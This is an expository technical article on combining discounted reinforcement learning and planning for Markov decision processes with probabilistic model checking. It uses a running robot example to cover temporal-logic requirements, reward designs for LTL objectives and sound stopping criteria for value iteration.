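# Combining approximate solution of Markov decision processes with formal model checking

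## What is a Markov decision process, and what do the two traditions ask of it?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At every step the process is in some state, a decision-maker picks one of the actions available there, and chance determines the next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Engineers and computer scientists use MDPs to model, for example, robots, machine maintenance and communication protocols.

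Two research traditions use this model. Researchers in operations research, and later in automated planning and reinforcement learning, looked for rules for choosing actions that earn a high reward, and came to accept approximate answers as the models grew. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, developed probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that compute whether a probabilistic model meets a precisely stated requirement. Combining the two is attractive because approximate methods can handle models too large for any model checker to hold in memory, while model checkers provide guarantees that approximate methods usually lack. Whether a combination keeps those guarantees depends on details, many of which come from what each tradition means by solving an MDP.

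### The model and its values

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling. For each state s and each action a available in s, the transition function gives a probability distribution over next states, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The labelling gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "goal" or "hazard".

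A small example makes this concrete. A robot stands at a junction and has to reach a goal. It has three actions:

- *fast*: a short cut of one step, which ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in a crash with probability 0.1;
- *slow*: a corridor that leads to the goal with certainty, in 20 steps;
- *wait*: the robot stays at the junction.

The model has 22 states: the junction, 19 positions along the corridor, the goal and the crash. In the corridor, the only action is to carry on. Once the robot reaches the goal or the crash, it stays there.

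A policy, also called a "strategy" or "scheduler" in verification papers, is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random. A memoryless deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The robot has only three such policies but infinitely many others, for instance "wait five steps, then go fast". Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a purely random process, called the induced Markov chain. Under "always fast", this chain makes a single random move, to the goal or to the crash, while under "always wait" it stays at the junction forever.

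The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected reward or the probability of success from there. If success means reaching the goal, the value of the junction is 0.9 under "always fast", 1 under "always slow" and 0 under "always wait".

Comparing policies one at a time soon becomes hopeless, since n states with k actions each allow kⁿ memoryless deterministic policies. Both traditions instead use the Bellman operator, which recomputes each state's value from the values of its successors under the best action. For the probability of reaching a goal it replaces a table of values V by

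new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The goal keeps the value 1, and states from which the goal is out of reach keep the value 0. Applying the operator to the true maximal probabilities leaves them unchanged. At the junction this means

V(junction) = max { 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0, V(start of corridor), V(junction) }.

Every corridor position has value 1, and no probability exceeds 1, so the maximal probability of reaching the goal is 1. The "always slow" policy attains it. This policy is memoryless and deterministic, and Baier, Hermanns and Katoen recall in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that every finite MDP has a policy of this kind that attains the maximal probability of reaching a set of target states.

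Value iteration, the most common algorithm, computes these numbers by applying the operator repeatedly. Suppose it starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and updates all states together in each sweep. After the first sweep the junction has value 0.9, because of *fast*. It stays at 0.9 for 18 more sweeps, while the value 1 spreads back from the goal along the corridor one position at a time, and rises to 1 in the twentieth sweep. Stopping as soon as the junction's value stayed the same between sweeps would therefore give 0.9 instead of 1. Finding a safe stopping rule is a separate research problem.

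The *wait* action, which looks pointless here, matters if we instead want the *minimal* probability of reaching the goal. The equation at the junction is then V = min { 0.9, 1, V }, and every number from 0 to 0.9 solves it. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0, because a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal.

### Discounted reward and reachability probability

Reinforcement learning usually builds the objective into the model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper that matches concepts of game theory with concepts of reinforcement learning, has a typical definition. Besides states, actions and transition probabilities, its MDP contains a bounded reward for every transition, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The decision-maker maximises the expected discounted reward,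 the expectation of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. This keeps the sum finite even when the process never ends, and the Bellman operator changes to match: it now takes the maximum over actions of the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define a Markov decision process with labels instead of a reward and a discount factor. This is because in verification the user writes each question separately, as a formula about those labels, and can check many formulas against one model. Modellers can add rewards where they need them, for example to track energy use or lost packets.

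The basic quantity in verification is the reachability probability, which is the probability of *ever* entering a given set of states, with no discount and no time limit. For the junction robot, arriving after one step counts the same as arriving after 20. A discounted objective that gives a reward of 1 on arrival multiplies the reward for the slow route by γ nineteen more times than the reward for the fast one, so the best policy for one measure may not be the best for the other.

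### Requirements in temporal logic

Verification states its requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time. Two such logics dominate work on MDPs.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention a robot that should inspect three sensors, in any order, while avoiding some area X. If "danger" labels the states of that area, the requirement in LTL is

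F sensor1 ∧ F sensor2 ∧ F sensor3 ∧ G ¬danger,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each run of the robot either satisfies this formula or violates it. Under a fixed policy the formula therefore has a probability, and the natural question is how high a policy can push it.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the probability threshold into the formula itself. A PCTL requirement for the junction robot is

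P≤0.1 [ F crash ],

in words: under every policy, the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.1. It holds. The most dangerous thing the robot can do is to go fast, and waiting first changes nothing. With a threshold of 0.05 the same requirement would fail. PCTL also allows time limits. The formula P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] demands arrival within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8, again under every policy, and it fails because the robot may wait. Even the best policy reaches the goal within 10 steps only with probability 0.9, since the slow route takes 20.

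Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker distinguish two problems. Verification checks whether a requirement holds under every policy, while synthesis looks for one policy under which it holds. If the robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.95, verification fails because "always fast" and "always wait" violate the requirement, but synthesis succeeds with "always slow". Nobody who designs a robot plans to let it choose the worst action, but checking every policy makes sense when the designer does not control the choices in the model. In a model of concurrent processes, the choices represent the order in which the processes happen to run, and in a model of a security protocol, they represent an attacker's moves.

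Model checkers reduce computing the probability of an LTL requirement, such as the one about the sensors, to computing a reachability probability. They first translate the formula into an automaton, a finite device that reads the run and tracks progress. Nine modes are enough for the sensors: one for each of the eight possible sets of sensors inspected so far, and one for "has entered the danger area". The model checker then builds a product model, in which each state records both the robot's situation and the automaton's mode. In this product it looks for end components, sets of states in which some policy can stay forever, and keeps those in which the robot satisfies the requirement by staying. Finally, it computes the maximal probability of reaching one of them. The resulting policy needs some memory, since the right move at a given spot depends on which sensors the robot has already inspected.

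Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, likewise observe that in practice the computation typically reduces to reachability. The difficulty is the size of the product. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the complexity of model checking an MDP grows polynomially with the size of the model but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For formulas with a single temporal operator over plain labels, which need no automaton, it grows only linearly with the formula's length.

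### Two histories

The first tradition began with broken machines. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine that turns out items one after another. Each item may be perfect or defective, or the machine may break down, with probabilities that depend on how long each possible source of trouble has gone unexamined. The operator can carry on, inspect or replace parts, and wants to keep the cost low. Bellman wrote the minimal expected cost of producing N items from state i as

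f_N(i) = min over q of [ b_i(q) + Σ a_ij(q) · f_N−1(j) ],

where q is a decision, b_i(q) its immediate cost and a_ij(q) the probability that it leads from state i to state j. This is the Bellman operator with costs in place of success probabilities. He proved that when every transition has a positive probability, the total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on where the machine starts.

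Howard (1960) added the second classical algorithm, policy iteration, in a book that introduces its methods with a toymaker's problem. Policy iteration computes the exact value of each state under the current policy, uses those values to switch to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Howard (2002) recalled that the method came out of proprietary work with the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. He was not free to describe that work at the time, so he used the toymaker as a stand-in.

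Planning and reinforcement learning both grew out of this work. Planning starts from a compact description of the model and searches for a policy. Reinforcement learning does not assume that the transition probabilities are known, and learns from experience instead. The field has since divided further, and *The communities of sequential decision problems* lists reinforcement learning, optimal control, decision analysis and stochastic search as separate communities, only some of which grew out of Bellman's work.

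Verification researchers came to the same model through efforts in the 1980s to prove randomised algorithms correct, which is hard when several processes run at once and each makes random choices. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) determined how hard it is to test whether a finite-state probabilistic program satisfies its specification. Baier and colleagues treat this work as the seminal contribution to MDP model checking. Hansson and Jonsson published the logic PCTL for Markov chains in 1994, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to MDPs a year later. Mature tools followed, including PRISM and, about a decade ago, Storm.

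These tools proved useful for mathematics as well as engineering. In 2005 McIver and Morgan studied an algorithm by which a ring of processes recovers from faults. They conjectured which starting configurations take longest to recover on average, and used probabilistic model checking to test the conjecture on particular cases. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that a general proof came more than ten years later.

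Klauck and colleagues found that new techniques had developed "largely independently in both communities", even though the two use similar models. Planners read problems in a language called PPDDL and several model checkers read one called JANI, so Klauck and colleagues had to write translators in both directions before they could run both kinds of tool on common problems. Contact has grown since then, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a growing synergy between verification and both planning and reinforcement learning, most visibly in robotics.

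### What each tradition delivers

Reinforcement learning algorithms and many planners produce a policy. For a large problem, the policy may be a neural network, and it is usually judged by its average reward over many simulated runs. This average is often what the user needs, but it does not show how much better another policy could do, and it gives only weak information about failures too rare to appear in the runs.

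A model checker produces a statement about the model. A tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, uses the example of Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit they like. The game's MDP has 22,469 states. The model checker Storm computed a maximal winning probability of 0.6314 and returned a policy that achieves it. It also found that games last between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, whatever the players do.

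The value 0.6314 is the maximum over all policies, including those that remember the entire game or choose at random. A learner might well find an equally good policy by trial and error, but its record of wins could not show that no better policy exists. The value applies to the model, so it is wrong for the real game if the real die is loaded. It is also accurate only to within the required numerical precision. When Volk and colleagues relaxed that precision from one millionth to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 for the same question.

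### State-space explosion

Statements of this kind normally require the tool to build the whole model, so the model's size becomes the obstacle. Modellers describe a large MDP through variables (a door is open or shut, a battery is charged or flat) rather than listing its states one by one, and the states are the possible combinations of the variables' values. With 30 yes/no variables there can be 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. Storing the value function as one 8-byte number per state then takes about 8.6 GB, and the transition probabilities usually need even more space. Each further yes/no variable doubles the total, so at 40 variables the value function alone takes about 8.8 TB.

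Verification researchers call this growth the state-space explosion problem, and operations researchers call it the curse of dimensionality. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) treats the two phrases as names for the same difficulty.

Model checkers have raised the limit on model size in several ways. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, split the state space into parts, stored them on a hard disk and loaded them into memory as needed. Their largest model had 3.5 billion states, and analysing it on an ordinary computer took less than 8 hours, 2 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. However, a model with only 32 yes/no variables can have more states than that.

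Other methods exploit regularity. A decision diagram is a graph that stores a large table compactly by sharing its repeated parts. For the Orchard game, Storm represents all 22,469 states with a diagram of only 88 nodes, and the nearly 45,000 transitions with one of 946 nodes. This kind of compression allowed an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol to handle Markov chains with more than 10 billion states. Irregular models compress less well. The diagrams become inefficient when a model contains many distinct probabilities, and also when an algorithm such as value iteration has to store ever-changing numbers in them (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020, *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*). Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically, and provably preserves the probability of every LTL formula. It removes 95% of the states of the Orchard model, but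 it cannot shrink a model in which no two states behave alike. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) still describes the size of the state space as a long-standing bottleneck.

Planners took a different approach, which Klauck and colleagues attribute to the questions the two communities ask. A model checker that supports complex temporal requirements often has to reconstruct the entire transition system. Planners mostly want to reach a goal from one given starting state, so their search algorithms can use information from the compact description to skip parts of the model that cannot belong to an optimal solution. Reinforcement learning goes further and gives up the table of state values. It fits a formula or a neural network to the values of the states the learner has visited, then uses that fit to estimate the values of all the others.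 A network with a few million parameters can therefore assign a value to every state of a model with 100 yes/no variables, which has about 10³⁰ states, but the fitting procedure does not ensure that any particular value is correct, or even that it errs on the safe side.

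## Why can the best discounted policy fail a formal requirement?

A planner can return a policy that violates a requirement even when it solves the discounted problem exactly.

Suppose the junction robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, multiplied by γ for every step it took to get there. The expected discounted reward is then 0.9γ for going fast and γ²⁰ for going slow. At γ = 0.99 these are 0.891 and 0.818, so the optimal discounted policy is to go fast, even though this carries a 10% risk of a crash that the robot could have avoided by going slow.

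The slow route is optimal only if γ¹⁹ exceeds 0.9, which means γ must be above roughly 0.9945. With a corridor of 200 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9995. It rises to about the same value if the corridor stays at 20 steps but the short cut's crash risk falls from 10% to 1%. For any γ below 1, a long enough corridor or a small enough crash risk makes the short cut optimal, so no fixed γ is safe for all models.

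One natural fix is to add a penalty c for crashing. Going fast is then worth γ(0.9 − 0.1c), and at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 1 is enough to make the robot go slow. But with the 200-step corridor, the slow route is worth only 0.134, so the penalty has to exceed 7.6. A very large penalty can also fail. If the corridor is closed, any penalty above 9 makes it optimal to wait at the junction forever. Waiting fails a requirement to reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, which the short cut would have met.

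A policy can earn more discounted reward than another and yet satisfy the requirement with probability 0 when the other satisfies it with probability 1. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel at the goal, returns to the junction in one step and starts again, with a reward of 1 per delivery. The requirement is G F goal, which means that at every point in time another delivery lies ahead, so the robot delivers infinitely often. A robot that always goes fast survives n trips with probability 0.9ⁿ, so it satisfies the requirement with probability 0. A robot that always goes slow satisfies it with probability 1. Yet at γ = 0.99 the discounted reward is 7.56 for always fast and 4.30 for always slow.

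*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that redesigning the reward cannot always remove the problem. For some models, no reward and discount factor chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that optimal policies also maximise the probability of reaching a goal, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. In the proof, one action leads straight to the goal and the other leads to a waiting state. If the first action never fails and the process never leaves the waiting state, only the first action reaches the goal, so the reward must favour it by some margin. Now suppose the first action fails very rarely, and the process moves from the waiting state to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The early steps are almost unchanged and discounting makes the later ones negligible, so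 the reward still favours the first action, even though only the second is now certain to reach the goal eventually.

### Why discount at all?

With discounting, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting table of values. This is because the discounted Bellman operator is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one application of the operator. Without discounting, every number from 0 to 0.9 solved the equation for the junction robot's minimal probability of reaching the goal. With discounting, the equation becomes V = min { 0.9γ, γ²⁰, γV }, whose only solution is V = 0.

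This benefit shrinks as γ approaches 1. The contraction argument guarantees that an initial error of 1 falls to 0.001 after about 690 sweeps at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.99999 it takes about 690,000 sweeps to guarantee the same reduction. Raising γ until the safe route has the higher value can therefore require many more sweeps.

In operations research, discounting can also represent interest or the risk that a process ends early. At 5% interest, a payment due in a year is worth about 0.95 of the same payment today. For a process that may end early, 1 − γ is the probability that it ends at each step. The value 0.818 is then the probability that the robot completes the slow route without breaking down, if it has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. A robot with that defect should take the short cut, so the discounted answer is wrong only if the robot has no such defect.

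Verification usually concerns events that should not count less because they happen later. At γ = 0.99, a crash after 1,000 steps carries about 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one. The number of steps also depends partly on how the system is modelled. Splitting one step of a protocol into two changes the discounted values but not the probability that the protocol eventually fails.

If delay matters, a requirement can state a deadline. Given 20 steps, the junction robot should go slow, since it then arrives with probability 1, but given 19 it should go fast. A robot that has wasted a step must therefore change its plan, so the best policy has to track how many steps remain. Baier and colleagues describe the same switch, from a safe, high-cost choice to a risky, low-cost one, when accumulated cost is limited. They note that finding the best policy under such a limit is PSPACE-hard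 even in MDPs without cycles, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

### Average reward and constraints

One way to drop the discount is to maximise the long-run average reward per step,

lim (1/t) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_t−1 ] as t grows.

If the original junction robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, its long-run average reward is 0.9 for fast, 1 for slow and 0 for waiting forever. These averages equal the probabilities of reaching the goal, and the length of the corridor no longer matters. Alur and colleagues showed that a similar construction works for every reachability requirement and, with the rewards reversed, for every requirement to stay in safe states. When the model is known, linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time.

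Average reward can favor the wrong policy when a requirement says that an event must happen infinitely often, because it measures how frequently the event happens. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that makes the event happen every ten steps with one that makes it happen at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. The first policy has the lower average reward, 0.1 compared with 0.5, but it satisfies the requirement with probability 1, while the second does so with probability 0.5.

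A reward that depends only on the current transition also cannot express requirements about the past. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) illustrates this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes its one visit and then drives around forever receives the same average reward as a car that never visits. A reward machine adds the missing memory with a small automaton that follows the run and chooses each reward according to its current mode.

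Constrained MDPs keep the discounted reward and add the requirement as a side condition. Suppose the junction robot should maximise its discounted reward at γ = 0.99 while crashing with probability at most 0.05. Always going fast exceeds the limit, while always going slow leaves some of it unused. The best policy chooses between them with a fair coin toss, which gives a crash probability of exactly 0.05 and a reward of about 0.855. A designer may not want the robot to use its whole crash allowance to gain speed, but the formulation makes that allowance explicit. The side condition must itself be undiscounted, because a limit on the *discounted* number of crashes gives very little weight to late ones.

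Model checkers can handle several requirements at once in a similar way. For finite MDPs, the combinations of probabilities that policies can achieve form a convex region with finitely many corners, so a user can inspect the whole trade-off. In *Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Systems under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Li (2022) addressed approximate planning by translating a class of PCTL formulas into constraints that must hold with a given probability, then fitting an upper bound on the value function from samples while enforcing those constraints. Li calls the method probabilistically complete, which means that it succeeds in the limit of many samples but guarantees little about any particular run.

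### From a temporal formula to a reachability problem

Model checkers avoid the difficulty with frequencies by reducing the LTL requirement to reachability. As for the robot with three sensors, they build an automaton from the requirement, combine it with the MDP into a product model, and find the product model's end components. For the delivery robot, an example requirement is G F goal ∧ G ¬crash.

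The automaton needs only two modes here, "no crash so far" and "crashed". It marks a step as accepting whenever the robot is at the goal and has not crashed so far. A run satisfies the requirement if and only if it contains infinitely many accepting steps, a rule known as the Büchi condition.

Some formulas, such as F G a ("from some point on, always a"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One alternative is a Rabin condition, a list of pairs of which at least one must hold. Each pair requires some events to occur infinitely often and others only finitely often. Another alternative is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For F G a, the policy uses an extra action to guess when a will start to hold permanently, and the automaton is deterministic after that. Automata are called "good-for-MDPs" if leaving such guesses to the policy doesn't lower the maximum probability of satisfying the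 requirement. They cover all ω-regular requirements, which are the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise and include everything expressible in LTL.

The product model pairs 22 robot states with two automaton modes, but only 22 of the 44 pairs can occur, because the automaton enters "crashed" exactly when the robot crashes. For every policy, the probability of satisfying the formula in the original model equals the probability of taking infinitely many accepting steps in the product.

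Strictly, an end component also specifies which actions are permitted in each of its states. No outcome of a permitted action may leave the set, and every state must be able to reach every other. The junction with *wait* is an end component, and so is the crash state. The junction, the corridor and the goal form another, with *slow* permitted at the junction. The junction and the goal with *fast* do not form one, because *fast* can end in a crash. Only the component with the corridor contains an accepting step, so it is the only accepting end component.

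Two facts justify the reduction. First, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Second, inside an end component, some policy visits every state infinitely often without leaving. The delivery robot starts inside the accepting component, so it can satisfy the requirement with probability 1. To do so, it must keep using the corridor, because waiting at the junction forever would keep it in the component without satisfying the requirement.

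### Rewards for a learner that does not know the model

A reinforcement learner can track the automaton's mode, but it has no model in which to find end components. Researchers have therefore tried to design rewards that lead an ordinary learning algorithm to the right policy in the product.

Rewarding every accepting step and discounting those rewards fails, as the delivery robot example shows (7.56 against 4.30). A 2014 scheme by Sadigh and colleagues based its rewards and penalties on a Rabin condition, one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample to this scheme on a grid of four cells. The robot moves at random from its starting cell to one of two neighbouring cells, and staying in either satisfies the requirement. A reward tied to one of them makes the robot leave the other and risk entering a forbidden cell. If both moves are equally likely, each reward leads to a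 policy that succeeds with probability 2/3, although staying in whichever cell the robot reaches first succeeds with certainty.

Hahn and colleagues instead added a sink, a state that the process never leaves. At each accepting step, the process jumps to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ, where ζ is just below 1. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches it with probability 1, while a run with only a few probably does not. For the delivery robot, always going slow reaches the sink with probability 1. Always going fast reaches it with probability 0.9(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9ζ), about 0.083 at ζ = 0.99, although it satisfies the requirement with probability 0.

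The method thus overrates policies that collect accepting steps before they fail. If some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, every ζ still gives the right optimum. Otherwise, the optimum can be wrong. Suppose a gate at the corridor jams on first use with probability 0.5, trapping the robot, and otherwise stays open for good. The best achievable probability of satisfying the requirement is then 0.5, and going slow beats going fast only if ζ exceeds 0.889. If the short cut crashes on one trip in a thousand instead of one in ten, ζ must exceed 0.999. Hahn and colleagues proved that a suitable threshold always exists. Any ζ that satisfies (1 − ζ) · f < δ is high enough, where f is the largest expected number of accepting steps before a run settles into its final end component, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both f and δ depend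 on the unknown transition probabilities.

*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) points out that this approach is attractive because the learner never has to find accepting end components, although the proofs use them. Hahn and colleagues tested it on 21 models with 3 to 122 states, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the learned probabilities. One model shows a practical limit. It has one policy that passes many accepting steps before it fails and another that succeeds with certainty, so in theory any ζ works. But after 20,000 training episodes at low values of ζ, the learner's estimates for the two policies were still about equal, and it mixed them, with a success probability of 0.5. It chose the policy that succeeds with certainty only as ζ approached 1.

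Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors instead of a sink. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount the future by γ_B; all other states give no reward and discount by γ, which must approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. A run that visited only accepting states would earn a total of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, and the steps between visits reduce this total only slightly. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that each policy's value tends to its probability of satisfying the requirement as γ tends to 1. Keeping γ below 1 also ensures that the learner has a unique solution to converge to, whereas undiscounted learning can converge to a wrong one when the model has end components.

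Their experiments used two product models, with 80 and 940 states. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a simulated robot learned to avoid a short route that carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. The same settings give the delivery robot's slow policy a value of 0.980 and its fast policy 0.083, close to their true success probabilities of 1 and 0. But a corridor of more than about 10,500 steps would reverse the order. As before, the proof gives a threshold for γ that depends on the smallest difference in success probability between two policies. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) made rewards more frequent by recording which of several accepting sets the run had already visited. They also proved their method correct for a discount factor "sufficiently close to one".

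Calculating these thresholds requires knowing the model, and anyone who knew it that well could use a model checker instead of learning. In practice, users pick a value such as 0.99999 and hope it is high enough. This is often reasonable on a small grid, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* removes the parameter from the reward by going back to averages. Rewarding every step inside an accepting end component would let the delivery robot collect reward by waiting at the junction, so the construction selects smaller accepting components with a single permitted action in each state, here the loop through the corridor. Its reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows that loop and 0 after it deviates. No policy's average reward then exceeds its probability of satisfying the requirement, and for every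 policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability. A policy within ε of the best average is therefore also within ε of the best probability.

Selecting these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the possible transitions are also unknown, the reward machine has to record every transition seen so far and revise its selection, which makes its size exponential.

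The algorithm in the 2024 paper still uses a discount factor to solve the average-reward problem. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, more accurately than in the round before. With probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal for the average reward. The slow route is the exact discounted optimum from round 181 for the original junction robot, and from round 1,890 with the 200-step corridor. Without the corridor's length, a learner cannot determine which round it needs, and no algorithm can bound the required number of samples for all models. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work for tasks that never end.

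### Discounting the logic instead

The opposite approach keeps the discount and changes the logic. A good argument for it is that undiscounted requirements can be very brittle. Suppose each trip through the delivery robot's corridor also carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. Under every policy, the robot now eventually crashes or stops delivering with probability 1, so the requirement G F goal has probability 0 and no longer gives any reason to prefer the corridor to the short cut. The change barely affects discounted reward. At γ = 0.999, always going slow is still worth about 47 and always going fast about 9, a ranking that is surely closer to what the robot's owner wants.

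Discounted LTL builds this tolerance into the temporal operators. In a simple version, a run that first reaches the goal after n steps satisfies F goal to degree γⁿ instead of fully. The junction robot's two routes then have the same values as before, 0.9γ and γ²⁰, so the short cut again has the higher value at γ = 0.99. But the user has now written the penalty for delay into the requirement, where others can read and dispute it. The result is no longer the probability of reaching the goal, so a user who needs a crash risk below 5% still has to state that limit separately.

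*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) identifies a further problem, which is that an optimal policy may need infinite memory if operators in a formula have different discount factors. No finite product model can provide that memory. The problem disappears when all operators share one factor, but then the user cannot, for example, discount slow deliveries heavily and late crashes only slightly.

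## When can an iterative solver safely stop?

Value iteration usually approaches the true values without ever reaching them, so a solver needs a rule for when to stop. Solvers usually stop once a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.

With a discount factor below 1, this rule comes with a guarantee. Let V* be the table of true values, V_k the table after k sweeps, and ‖V − W‖ the largest difference between two tables in any state. The discounted Bellman operator multiplies such distances by at most γ, so

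‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ ‖V_k−1 − V*‖ ≤ γ ( ‖V_k−1 − V_k‖ + ‖V_k − V*‖ ).

Solving for the error gives

‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ‖V_k − V_k−1‖.

With discount factor γ, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any value during the last iteration. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so a user who can accept an error of 0.001 may stop when no value changes by more than about 0.00001. At γ = 0.99999 the factor is 99,999, and the threshold has to be about a thousand times smaller. Reachability probabilities correspond to γ = 1, where the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

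Model checkers nevertheless used the same test for reachability probabilities for years. The test does no harm on the junction robot if it covers every state, because some corridor position's value changes from 0 to 1 in every sweep while the junction's value stays at 0.9.

A robot stuck in sand defeats the test completely. In each step it stays put with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it reaches the goal or crashes, each with probability p/2. It has no choices to make. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.5, whatever the value of p. Value iteration from 0 gives

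V_k = ½ (1 − (1 − p)^k).

Suppose p is one in a million. The first sweep raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops immediately and reports a probability of almost 0. A solver with a relative threshold, which applies to the change divided by the new value, runs for about 693,000 sweeps and stops near 0.25, half the true value.

After k sweeps the remaining error is ½(1 − p)^k, while the last change was ½p(1 − p)^(k−1). The error is therefore (1 − p)/p times the last change, or about 1/p times for small p. This is the discounted formula with 1 − p in place of γ. For this robot, a user could set the threshold to 10⁻¹² and get an error of 10⁻⁶ after 13.1 million sweeps. In a large model, however, the corresponding factor depends on how slowly runs leave its loops, which nobody can determine from the last change. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) stress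 in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the threshold, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most probabilistic model checkers, generally has no formal relation to the final error.

Wrong answers also occur for less extreme models. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, gave PRISM and Storm a small MDP with a maximal probability of 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but neither output showed the size of its error. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, write that even the most widely used model checkers could return arbitrarily wrong results. In theory, a solver can run value iteration for exponentially many sweeps and then round to the exact value, but this is far too slow in practice.

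### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege proposed a remedy called interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, using a lower table that starts with 0 in every undecided state and an upper table that starts with 1. The Bellman operator is monotone, meaning larger inputs never produce smaller outputs, so the lower table stays below the true values and the upper table stays above them. The solver stops when the two tables are close enough.

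For the stuck robot, the bounds after k sweeps are ½(1 − (1 − p)^k) and ½(1 + (1 − p)^k), so the gap between them is (1 − p)^k. With p = 10⁻⁶, the gap falls to 10⁻⁶ after about 13.8 million sweeps. Stopping after one million gives bounds of 0.316 and 0.684, which are far apart but correct. On the MDP for which PRISM and Storm had given wrong results, interval iteration gave a correct result after roughly 300,000 iterations.

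End components can prevent the gap from closing at all. Close the corridor of the junction robot, so that it can only go fast or wait. The maximal probability of reaching the goal is then 0.9, and the lower bound reaches it in one sweep. The upper bound obeys

U(junction) = max { 0.9, U(junction) },

where the second term comes from waiting. It starts at 1 and stays at 1 forever. Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves the equation, because waiting keeps whatever value the junction already has.

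Solvers fix this by collapsing end components before they iterate. For maximal probabilities, they replace each end component with a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. This does not change the answer, because some policy can get from any state in an end component to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same maximal probability. At the junction, only *fast* remains, the equation becomes U = 0.9, and the two bounds agree after one sweep. An end component that has no way out and does not contain the goal gets the value 0.

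Minimal probabilities need different treatment. A policy can avoid the goal by staying in an end component that doesn't contain it, so every such component has the value 0, and the solver can merge it with the crash state.

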